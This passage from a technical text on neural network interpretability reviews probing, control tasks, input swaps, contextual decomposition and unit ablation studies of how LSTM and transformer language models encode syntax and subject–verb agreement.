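| Cumulative result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

The cumulative procedure in effect removes the brackets and computes 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. Both procedures give −1 at the end, but after the 3 the cumulative one holds 6 and the other holds −1.

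Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict each row from the states of the best GRU. They used linear probes so that the probe would only read out a value and not compute it. For example, the mode at the 3 above is the product of two minus signs. If the network stored each sign in its own unit, as 1 or −1, and never multiplied them, a probe with a hidden layer could do the multiplication itself and appear to find the mode. A linear probe could not, because no linear boundary separates the cases with equal signs from those with unequal ones.

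The probe results fit the cumulative procedure better than the recursive one. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative result and 0.52 with the recursive result. A probe for the mode was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time on those with nine.

The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on left-branching expressions such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2) but poorly on right-branching ones such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))). Right-branching expressions should be easier for this procedure, because it stores the mode at each opening bracket and retrieves it at the closing one, and in these expressions all the closing brackets come after the last number, when the mode no longer matters. The GRUs' own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the probes'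 poor results may reflect a real weakness of the network.

Hupkes later proposed that the networks store the mode only at brackets that follow a minus sign. In a left-branching expression, all the brackets open before the first minus sign, so there is nothing to store. Further probes supported this idea. The states of nearly all the GRUs and LSTMs recorded whether the current position was inside a bracket that a minus sign applied to, and how many brackets had to close before the minus sign stopped applying. The probe for whether the position was inside such a bracket had weights spread over several units.

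The difference between the two kinds of expression may also have a simpler cause. In a left-branching expression, whether to add or subtract a number depends only on the operator just before it, while in a right-branching one it depends on all the operators so far. A network that relied too much on the latest operator would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The probes for the scope of minus signs suggest that the networks recorded more than the latest operator, but don't show how much they used that information.

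### Syntactic depth across LSTM layers

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, asked whether the higher layers of an LSTM represent larger phrases. They tried to predict each word's part of speech and the labels of the three phrases above it in the syntax tree. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "cabinet" is a noun inside a noun phrase ("the cabinet"), which is inside a prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet"), which is inside a larger noun phrase.

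They examined a dependency parser, a semantic role labeller, the encoder of an English–German translator and a language model. All four combined LSTMs that ran in both directions, so they could use the whole sentence, and it is fair to test them for labels from the full parse. The probes had a hidden layer of 300 units and were trained on sentences not used to train the networks. The table gives the highest accuracy in per cent, with the layer where it occurred in brackets. Layer 0 is the input. The baseline gives each word its most frequent label.

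| Label | Baseline | Parser | Role labeller | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 99.9 (0) | 90.6 (1) | 92.7 (1) |
| Phrase one level up | 81.9 | 93.8 (3) | 88.9 (2) | 90.9 (3) |
| Phrase two levels up | 54.2 | 82.5 (4) | 75.5 (3) | 77.8 (4) |
| Phrase three levels up | 45.1 | 71.8 (4) | 64.5 (3) | 67.5 (4) |

In these three networks, labels from higher in the tree were easiest to read from higher layers. (The parser's 99.9% is unsurprising, since it received correct part-of-speech tags as input.) Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer builds on the simpler syntax in the layer below.

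The language model fits this account less well. Its accuracy peaked in the second layer both for parts of speech, at 93.6%, and for all three phrase labels, so its peaks do not show the order found in the other networks. At that layer it was nearly as accurate as the parser on phrases, although it had trained without any syntactic labels, which is good evidence that it encoded information about phrases.

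In another test, the probe received the vectors of two words and predicted whether a dependency linked them. Half of the pairs were linked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For the language model, accuracy rose from 62% at the input to 80% in the third layer, then fell to 73% in the fourth.

### What the controls measure

The baseline in the table, which uses only the identity of the word, reaches 88% accuracy for parts of speech, so the translator's 93% is a lead of under 5 percentage points. Its lead is more than 22 points for phrases three levels up, which is much better evidence that the states contain information about context. But the baseline doesn't show what a probe relies on, and a probe might still get most of its accuracy from recognising words.

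Another control, as with the translation network, is to run the same probe on an untrained network and measure how much training the network improves accuracy. The difference can be small. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used such a baseline, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that a probe on ELMo's second layer was about as accurate on parts of speech as a probe on random representations. Taken alone, this would suggest that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

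Hewitt and Liang disagreed with that conclusion and used control tasks to show why. A control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cabinet" might get tag 17 in every sentence. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

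$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) correctly predicted 94.28% of real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% of random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 19.80 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Selectivity was far lower on the random representations than on the second layer, although part-of-speech accuracy was similar. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on random representations relied heavily on word identity, and that the probe on the second layer had to use something else that ELMo had learned.

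If word identity is easier to recover from lower layers, a probe can be more accurate there on parts of speech even if those layers do not represent grammatical categories any better. Hewitt and Liang suggest this explanation for the difference between ELMo's two layers. It may also apply to the results of Blevins and colleagues, whose probes had a hidden layer, which makes it easier to memorise words. Control tasks would show how much of the peak they found for parts of speech in the lower layers comes from memorisation.

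Selectivity has its own weakness, because a high control score can mean either that the probe memorises well or that the state makes the word easy to recognise. Each random tag depends on the word, and the states contain information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* attributes a conflict between two tests to the assumption that the states cannot encode these tags, so that all success on them is due to the probe. Its probe was the least selective of those compared, although a different test had found the reverse. Selectivity is clearest when only the probe or only the state varies, as when Hewitt and Liang applied the same kind of probe to two layers.

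Description length measures how much effort it takes to learn the label from the states. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the states. The sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and so on. If the first block has n labels, the total length is

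$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{i \ge 2} S_i$$

where S_i is the total surprisal, in bits, of the labels in block i under the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

In an invented example, 1,000 labels for singular or plural take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. With a probe trained on one network's states, the first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 280. A probe trained on a second network learns more slowly. The first 100 labels again take 100 bits, the next 400 take 0.8 bits each and the last 500 take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 470. The second probe ends up more accurate, so the second network could score higher on a test of final accuracy. The first network has the shorter description length because its states make grammatical number easier to learn. Memorising words increases the description length, since the probe has to see each word before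 it can predict its label.

The arithmetic study partly avoids these problems because it compared two hypotheses using the same states and the same kind of probe, so a general advantage of the probe would help both. One of the two sequences might still be easier to extract from any recurrent network that reads the same expressions. Fitting both probes to an untrained GRU would test this.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

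Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. If networks used the syntax that probes find, one might expect networks with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on automatic parses of the Penn Treebank, applied them to the grammatical sentences of BLiMP, and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

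None of the probes' scores significantly predicted overall accuracy in the statistical sense. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, after adjusting for sample size. For subject–verb agreement it accounted for less than 1%, and models with higher probe scores were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

The only significant relation was for agreement between words such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, and Agarwal and colleagues distrust it. Their control probe, trained to recover similarities between context-independent word vectors, had nothing to do with syntax but still significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation between a probe's performance and the model's accuracy on one type of sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the syntax the probe was trained to recover.

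A whole-tree score includes many links that are irrelevant to any given pair, which could hide a real relation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked, on four difficult sets of pairs, whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, success on the link did not match success on the pair in roughly 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

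A sample of 32 models could be too small to reveal a weak relation, and the probes might miss syntax that the models encode in another form. But the results show that a high probe score cannot substitute for a behavioural test.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues help explain the mismatch in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained structural probes on the 16th layer of three transformers and tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences. The probes tended to link words that were close together. Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as adverbs can, lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often linked the verb to both nouns, which gives the wrong tree.

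The probe and language models also made errors on different kinds of sentences. Distractor nouns harm a model's choice of verb, but Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probe had more trouble when the two nouns had the same number. A model could therefore choose the right verb in a sentence where the probe links the wrong words. The researchers suggest several causes, including a training treebank in which most links join neighbouring words, syntax that the models encode non-linearly, and errors by the models themselves.

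The review by Graichen and colleagues supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Of 147 studies that used probes on transformers, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena. In behavioural tests, results were clearly better for some phenomena, such as agreement, than for others, such as negative polarity items. If probe success reflected what models can do, one would expect it to vary similarly. The comparison is rough, because the review only recorded whether each study reported success, mixed results or failure, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

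### What probes can still establish

Probing is still useful despite these results. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes made errors but recovered syntactic links far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words, so linear distance alone doesn't explain the scores. The probes also generally did better than the models' raw vectors. Unlike a behavioural test, a probe can show where information becomes readable. It also gives researchers a direction along which to alter the state.

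A more detailed measure than a total score may also be more closely related to behaviour. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained structural probes on successive layers of BERT and calculated at which layer each part of the tree emerged. If S(ℓ) is the score using layers up to ℓ, the average layer is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

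so each layer counts in proportion to the improvement it brings. Phrases such as the subject emerged in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents. In 1,000 agreement pairs with a noun between subject and verb, the layer at which the main verb's links emerged differed between BERT's successes and failures. But the smaller BERT model got 984 of the pairs right, which leaves only 16 failures to compare, and a difference in timing doesn't show that the timing caused the errors.

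### Probing a recurrent state

All of this recent evidence comes from transformers, and Graichen and colleagues excluded recurrent networks from their review. The controls need only vectors and labels, so they apply to recurrent networks without change, and Hewitt and Liang's figures already come from LSTMs. Applying the findings about the gap between probe scores and behaviour to recurrent networks requires more care.

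For one kind of property, the gap cannot occur in a recurrent language model. The softmax layer gives each word a score that is a linear function of the top layer's state. If v_are and v_is are the rows of the output matrix V for the two verbs, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = (v_{\text{are}} - v_{\text{is}}) \cdot h_t$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe for the number of the verb. If a network chooses correctly between these two verbs in 95% of agreement pairs, some linear probe at that position must make the same choice with at least 95% accuracy. (Transformers have the same property in their final layer.) A researcher therefore learns nothing new from training a probe there. Probes are more informative at earlier words, in lower layers or in the cell state, where they can show how the network retains the number of "keys" while reading "to the cabinet".

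A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by finding something the network doesn't use. This is as likely in a recurrent network as in a transformer. Elman's networks distinguished relative clauses even where the task didn't require it, and a probe could have detected the difference.

Structural probes suit left-to-right recurrent networks less well than transformers. These probes measure the distance between the states at two words, such as "keys" and "are". A transformer can compare its vectors for the two words through attention, but a recurrent network at "are" has only what later states have kept from the state after "keys". The distance between the two states may match the distance between the words in the syntax tree, but the network cannot measure it. Successive states also tend to be similar, which could strengthen the bias towards linking neighbouring words.

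A probe for something the network could hold in a single state avoids this difficulty. The running total in the arithmetic study is one example. For English, the label could be the grammatical number of a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, or the contents of a parser's stack.

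## Changing the input to separate rival hypotheses

Two hypotheses can fit a unit's activity equally well, as with the invented unit on `((1+2))`. To separate them, the researcher needs an input for which they predict different activity. With ordinary text, researchers usually change one word in a sentence and run the network again.

### Baseline and treatment swaps

DeepBase includes a procedure of this kind for checking units with high affinity scores. Sellam and colleagues keep everything before position k fixed and replace only the symbol s_k. A baseline swap puts in a symbol s^b that leaves the value of the hypothesis function unchanged. A treatment swap puts in a symbol s^t that changes it. For each swap, they record how much the units' activity at position k changes:

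$$\Delta^b = \mathrm{act}(s^b) - \mathrm{act}(s_k), \qquad \Delta^t = \mathrm{act}(s^t) - \mathrm{act}(s_k)$$

If the units track the property, treatment swaps should change their activity more than baseline swaps do. Otherwise, the two sets of changes should be similar.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of units detects coordinating conjunctions, and the sentence is "He watched Rick and Morty." Replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline swap because "or" is also a conjunction, while replacing "and" with "chicken" is a treatment swap.

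Because the prefix is fixed, the recurrent network reaches position k in the same state every time, so any difference in activity there must come from the new symbol. But "chicken" is a noun, is rarer than "and", and makes the sentence ungrammatical, so units that detect function words in general, or that react to unexpected words, would pass this test too. Replacing "and" with "near" would be more informative, since "He watched Rick near Morty" is grammatical and "near" is a function word but not a conjunction.

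To compare the two sets of changes, Sellam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each change i, let a_i be its average distance from the other changes of the same kind and b_i its average distance from the changes of the other kind. The score is the average over all changes of

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score is close to 1 when the two kinds of swap form separate clusters and around 0 when they overlap. In an invented example, if two baseline swaps change a unit by 0 and 0.1, and two treatment swaps change it by 0.8 and 0.9, the score is about 0.87. It would be the same if the baseline swaps had caused the large changes and the treatment swaps the small ones, so a researcher has to check which kind of swap had the larger effect.

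### Three hypotheses about nested brackets

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which units track a property, so it is hard to tell whether the procedure works. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained a network while pushing some of its units towards a known hypothesis. They used the artificial language that Strobelt and colleagues had explored with LSTMVis, which has strings such as `0(1(2((44))))`. Every string opens four brackets and then closes them. Digits giving the current depth can appear before each opening bracket, and any number of 4s can appear inside the innermost pair.

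The network had 16 units and learned to predict the next character. An extra term in the training loss pushed four of the units to follow a chosen hypothesis function:

$$g = w\,g_h + (1-w)\,g_T$$

Here g_T is the prediction loss, g_h measures how far the four units are from the hypothesis function, and w was 0.5 by default. Sellam and colleagues then fitted a sparse logistic regression to the units, kept those with large weights, and tested them with swaps. This gives only a rough standard of correctness, because a simple property may need just one of the four units.

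The first hypothesis was that the units detect brackets. Baseline swaps exchanged "(" and ")", and treatment swaps replaced "(" with a digit. The two kinds of change formed clear clusters for the selected units but overlapped for randomly chosen units. The selected units also had higher silhouette scores than the random ones at every value of w.

The baseline swaps in this test always produced impossible strings, because the grammar never allows "(" and ")" after the same prefix. A unit that reacted to impossible strings might therefore distinguish the two kinds of swap without detecting brackets. If units throughout the network reacted this way, though, the random units should have done so too.

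The second hypothesis was that the units detect a depth of 4. The table shows why this is hard to distinguish from detecting the character "4". Depth in the table is the number of brackets still open after each character.

| | 0 | ( | 1 | ( | 2 | ( | ( | 4 | 4 | ) | ) | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth is 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
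| Character is "4" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only at the fourth opening bracket and have a correlation of 0.78, but the swaps separate them. A depth detector should stay on when a "4" is replaced with another digit, which leaves the depth at 4, but turn off when it is replaced with "(", which changes the depth. A detector of the character "4" should turn off in both cases. Sellam and colleagues could not distinguish the units' responses to the two kinds of swap, and concluded that the units had probably learned to recognise the character.

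So even units trained to follow a hypothesis function learned something simpler that gave nearly the same values. The training data gave them no reason not to, because the digit 4 never appears at any other depth. For the same reason, a "3" at depth 4 never appeared in training. A unit that tracked depth but updated its value to match each digit would also turn off there. Testing the units at the fourth opening bracket, before any digit, would avoid the conflict between digit and depth. The units that Strobelt and colleagues found in a different network were on at the fourth level even without a digit, so networks trained on this language don't have to rely on the character.

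The third hypothesis was that the units track the current depth, whatever it is. None of the selected units did better than random ones in this test. Sellam and colleagues attribute this to the hypothesis being almost identical to the task. The network needs the depth to predict the next character, since depth determines which digit can come next and whether a bracket can open or close. All 16 units, including the random ones used for comparison, are therefore likely to carry some information about depth. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the selected units track depth. Comparing them with units from an untrained network might be more informative.

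### Testing what a unit retains

A swap at position k, measured at position k, shows only how a unit reacts to the current symbol. Agreement depends on what the network retains, so the researcher has to change an earlier word and measure the activity later. Suppose a unit is active after "The keys to the cabinet". It might mark a plural subject, retain a trace of the particular word "keys", or respond to the latest noun. Three edits separate these hypotheses, if the researcher measures the unit after the last word of the phrase each time:

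| Edit | Plural subject | Trace of "keys" | Number of latest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys → doors | No change | Change | No change |
| keys → key | Change | Change | No change |
| cabinet → cabinets | No change | No change | Change |

Each hypothesis predicts a different column. Behavioural tests could not distinguish the first two. One sentence isn't enough to decide between them, because "doors" and "keys" may happen to affect the unit similarly.

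### Leaving out one word at a time

The edits so far each test a hypothesis that the researcher already has. Another approach is to remove every word in turn, measure the effect, and compare the results with a parser's labels. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect with an omission score. If h_end(S) is the network's state at the end of sentence S, and S∖i is the same sentence without its i-th word, then

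$$\mathrm{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{end}(S),\, h_{end}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a word scores 0 if removing it doesn't change the direction of the state.

They applied this to Imaginet, a network with two GRU pathways that read the same image captions and share their word vectors. One pathway predicts a vector representing the image, and the other predicts the next word. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the image pathway had high scores for "baby" and "bed". When they removed "baby", the image that best matched the pathway's output showed an adult man on a bed.

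Across the captions of 5,000 images, the image pathway's scores were high for nouns, lower for adjectives and lower still for verbs, while most function words had little effect. The word-predicting pathway's scores were more even, and it was more sensitive than the image pathway to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Since the two pathways receive the same captions and share word vectors, the difference most likely comes from what they learned to predict.

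Kádár and colleagues also asked whether the effect of a word depends on its grammatical function. In the image pathway, nouns such as "dog", "clock" and "zebra" had high omission scores as subjects and low ones as conjuncts, as in "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". To separate function from position, they fitted regressions that predict a word's omission score from the word itself, its position and its dependency label. The table gives the share of variance that each regression explained in new data. It includes a separate language model and a network that can't use word order because it predicts the image from the sum of the word vectors.

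| | Word | Word and position | Word and label | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Word-predicting pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Image pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |

In both networks that predict words, position matters far more than the label, as expected, because the scores are measured at the end of the sentence. In the image pathway, the label explains slightly more than position, and adding it to word and position raises the share explained from 0.506 to 0.523. Kádár and colleagues take this as evidence that the pathway is sensitive to grammatical function.

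The evidence is weaker than it may look, because the gain of 0.017 is close to the 0.015 in the separate language model. The sum of word vectors gains 0.009 even though its output doesn't depend on word order, and there too the label explains more than position. Kádár and colleagues suggest that the sum's gains come from words missing from the data used to fit the regression. Whatever the cause, it could also account for part of the image pathway's gain.

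The labels can mislead too. In the 2016 preprint of the same article, which used a different parser, "zebra" had unexpectedly high scores as a modifier of another noun. The parser had often analysed "zebra browsing" as if "zebra" modified "browsing", while the network gave the word the weight of a subject. "Water" also had unexpectedly high scores as a modifier, but because it greatly changes what the picture shows in phrases such as "water skiing" and "water balloon", not because of parsing errors. Kádár and colleagues had to read the captions to find these different explanations.

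### Dividing the state between a phrase and its context

An omission score has no sign, so it doesn't show which prediction a word supports. A related method, leave-one-out, replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the log probability of the output. This change has a sign, but it includes the word's interactions with everything around it. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the example of "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase from a restaurant review. The word "favorite" is strongly positive by itself, but leave-one-out and three other methods rated it as negative or neutral in this context.

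Their own method, contextual decomposition, leaves the input unchanged. It splits both vectors of an LSTM into a part β that comes from a chosen phrase and a part γ that involves other words:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Multiplying the final β by the output matrix gives the phrase's contribution to the score of each possible output.

Two operations in the LSTM make the split difficult. The sigmoid and tanh functions act on sums of several inputs, and tanh(y₁ + y₂) is not the same as tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average over the possible orders. For two inputs, the share of y₁ is

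$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

With y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, the shares are about 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) ≈ 0.76.

The other difficulty is that gates multiply values. If the add gate is i_β + i_γ and the candidate content is g_β + g_γ, their product has four terms:

$$i_\beta g_\beta + i_\beta g_\gamma + i_\gamma g_\beta + i_\gamma g_\gamma$$

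Only the first term goes to β, because the other three involve words outside the phrase. Bias terms, the constants inside each gate, need additional rules. Repeating this at every step gives the final split.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people have labelled the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. They took long phrases whose label was the opposite of the whole review's and compared the scores of the positive phrases with those of the negative ones. On a measure where 1 means complete separation, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a gradient method 0.61 and leave-one-out 0.58. They also measured the effect of negation by taking the score for a phrase like "isn't a bad film" and subtracting the scores for "isn't" and "a bad film". The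 resulting values clearly differed between negations that make a phrase positive and those that make it negative.

These tests show that the scores match human labels. But the LSTM might reach its answer in a way the labels don't reflect, and then a faithful method's scores should differ from them. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so the correct explanation was known in advance. Hao tested five methods, including one that removes parts of the input, but did not test contextual decomposition.

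The two parts always add up to the full state, but there is no single correct way to divide it. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words is itself a source of error.

### Singular and masculine as defaults

How the method treats interactions between a phrase and its context is particularly important for agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the LSTM can store the number of "boys" in its cell state, but gates that respond to "near the car" determine how much of it remains at the verb. The original method assigns the product of the stored value and these gates to the context, so it doesn't count this information as a contribution from "boys". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, changed the rule so that content from the phrase being studied, here "boys", still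 counts as that phrase's contribution when the context controls the gate. Content from the context doesn't count as the phrase's contribution when the phrase controls the gate. They could also measure how much of a prediction came from the network's bias terms instead of the words.

Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. The plural verb depended strongly on a plural subject, but the singular verb did not depend in the same way on a singular one. Singular appears to be a default built into the network's weights, which a plural subject has to override. They found a similar asymmetry for pronouns in sentences like "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". Masculine was the default, and the gender of the nouns mattered mainly for feminine pronouns. A large LSTM from Google gave similar results.

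This fits the preference for singular verbs that Marvin and Linzen suspected from their LSTM's errors. In a treebank, singular and plural have equal status, but a network that defaults to singular only needs to mark plural subjects. A search for units that turn on for singular subjects might then find nothing, even in a network that gets agreement right. A probe wouldn't reveal this asymmetry, because it can predict "singular" from the absence of a plural mark.

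The size of the default depends partly on the method. Murdoch and colleagues always added the bias term first when they calculated the shares. Jumelet and colleagues averaged over every order, because adding the bias first gives it a larger share. Jumelet and colleagues made this change after reviewers had read their paper, and it changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

### What else an edit changes

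Removing a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, as in "a sits on a bed". It also brings the earlier words closer to the end, where they may have more influence. Replacing the word's vector with zeros keeps the other words in their positions, but the network never received such a vector in training. In both cases, the output may change a lot because the input is strange, not because the word is important.

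Grammatical edits have side effects as well. Changing "keys" to "key" changes the subject's number, but also the word's frequency and the contexts in which it usually occurs. If the network reads one character at a time, the edit also moves all later characters one step earlier. Researchers can reduce these problems by using many different nouns, so that only the change in number is common to all the edits. They can also match baseline and treatment swaps for surprisal, so that the network assigns both about the same probability.

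Changing the input cannot show which unit caused the prediction to change, whatever words we choose. When "keys" becomes "key", a unit may change and the prediction may switch from "are" to "is", but the edit also changes other units, and any of them could have caused the switch.

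## Changing the hidden state to test whether a feature is used

Researchers test which units affect the choice of verb by changing the network's hidden state while keeping the sentence the same. If a unit carries the subject's number in "The key to the cabinets", changing only that unit after "cabinets" should shift probability from "is" to "are".

The output matrix V determines how changing a top-layer unit at the last step before the verb affects the prediction. The log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities is a linear function of the state, so each unit adds its value times the difference between its output weights for the two verbs. Suppose a unit has the value −0.8 and output weights of −1.5 for "is" and 1.0 for "are". It adds (−1.5 − 1.0) × (−0.8) = 2 to the log ratio, which multiplies the odds of "is" over "are" by e² ≈ 7.4. Setting the unit to zero at this step removes that factor.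 The effect of a change at an earlier word has no such simple formula because the altered state passes through the gates at every later step, so researchers have to run the network to see it.

### Ablating units

Ablation sets chosen units to zero, or to their average activation over a corpus. A large drop in subject-verb agreement accuracy shows that the network's choice of verb depended on those units. It doesn't show that they encoded grammatical number, because ablating a unit that keeps many others in their normal range would also cause a drop. To check whether the damage is specific, researchers measure accuracy on other kinds of sentences and ablate random sets of the same number of units.

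Zero is not always a neutral value. If a unit is strongly negative after singular subjects and near zero after plural ones, setting it to zero marks the subject as plural instead of removing the information about grammatical number. Replacing a unit's value with its average has a different drawback, since the average may lie between two values and be one that the network never produces.

If ablating a unit doesn't lower accuracy, the network may not use that unit, or other units may hold copies of the same information. Ablating units one at a time won't reveal these copies. Ablating every group of units is impractical, because a network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples. Researchers therefore need another way to choose which units to remove together.

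### Two units that carry number across a distance

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues ablated, one at a time, every unit of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units. They used short word lists to generate seven types of sentence, from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural.

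Only units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the sentences with a distractor noun. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a loss of less than 10%.

| Words before the verb | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
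| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

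Removing unit 776 seriously hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. General damage to the network would have hurt performance on both kinds of subject. The singular unit seemed unimportant on the Wikipedia sentences, which is one reason the researchers recommend constructed sentences for this kind of work.

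Removing the plural unit did not make the network simply follow the latest noun. A network that did so would score 0% on "The boys near the car" and 100% on "The boys near the cars", but this one scored 48% and 78%, so something else must also affect its predictions. One influence may be the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in this network. Removing the plural unit hurt accuracy on "The boys near the cars" much more than removing the singular unit hurt it on "The boy near the car", although the latest noun matches the subject in number in both sentences. The full network's scores fit a singular default less well, since it did worse on "The boy near the cars" than on "The boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is because the English plural verb form is more frequent, as it is identical to the infinitive.

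They also recorded the gates of the two units. When a singular subject arrives, the singular unit's add gate opens and its cell state takes a negative value. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the add gate near 0, so a later noun hardly changes the stored value. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. This is close to the solution sketched earlier for storing number in one coordinate of an LSTM, except that the add gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", where the second noun determines the number.

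The singular unit has negative output weights to singular verb forms, and its value is negative after a singular subject. Their product is positive, so it raises the probability of those forms.

### Short-range number units

Ablating either number unit had little effect when the verb came immediately after the subject, so other units must also carry number. To look for them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the hidden state at the subject, excluding units 776 and 988. They then applied it to the hidden state at each later word in sentences with a distractor.

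They measured the classifier's success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random plural-subject sentence a higher "plural" score than a random singular-subject one. Guessing gives 0.5. In "The boys near the car", the AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the distractor, "car". The classifier was then consistently wrong, so the rest of the state had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. Classifiers that read only unit 776 or only unit 988 stayed accurate throughout.

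The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units, of which they tested 1,000. Ablating single units had not reduced accuracy on the easiest of these sentences, so a search that ablates one unit at a time can miss a feature that has backup copies.

They also noticed that the long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggested that short-range units interfered, but did not test this. If they are right, a probe on unit 776 would find the correct number in sentences that the network gets wrong.

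### Units that track syntactic structure

The number units have to keep a value until the right verb arrives, so something must control their gates. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track the structure of the sentence. They labeled each word with its depth, the number of phrases still open at that word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the labels are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4. Words late in a sentence tend to be more deeply nested, so they sampled 4,033 words whose position and depth were uncorrelated. A linear regression on the states explained 85% of the variation in depth.

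A small group of units had unusually large weights in this regression. Ablating the group lowered accuracy on agreement across an intervening noun more than ablating random groups did. The difference was significant in four of the five tests and marginal in the other (p = 0.052).

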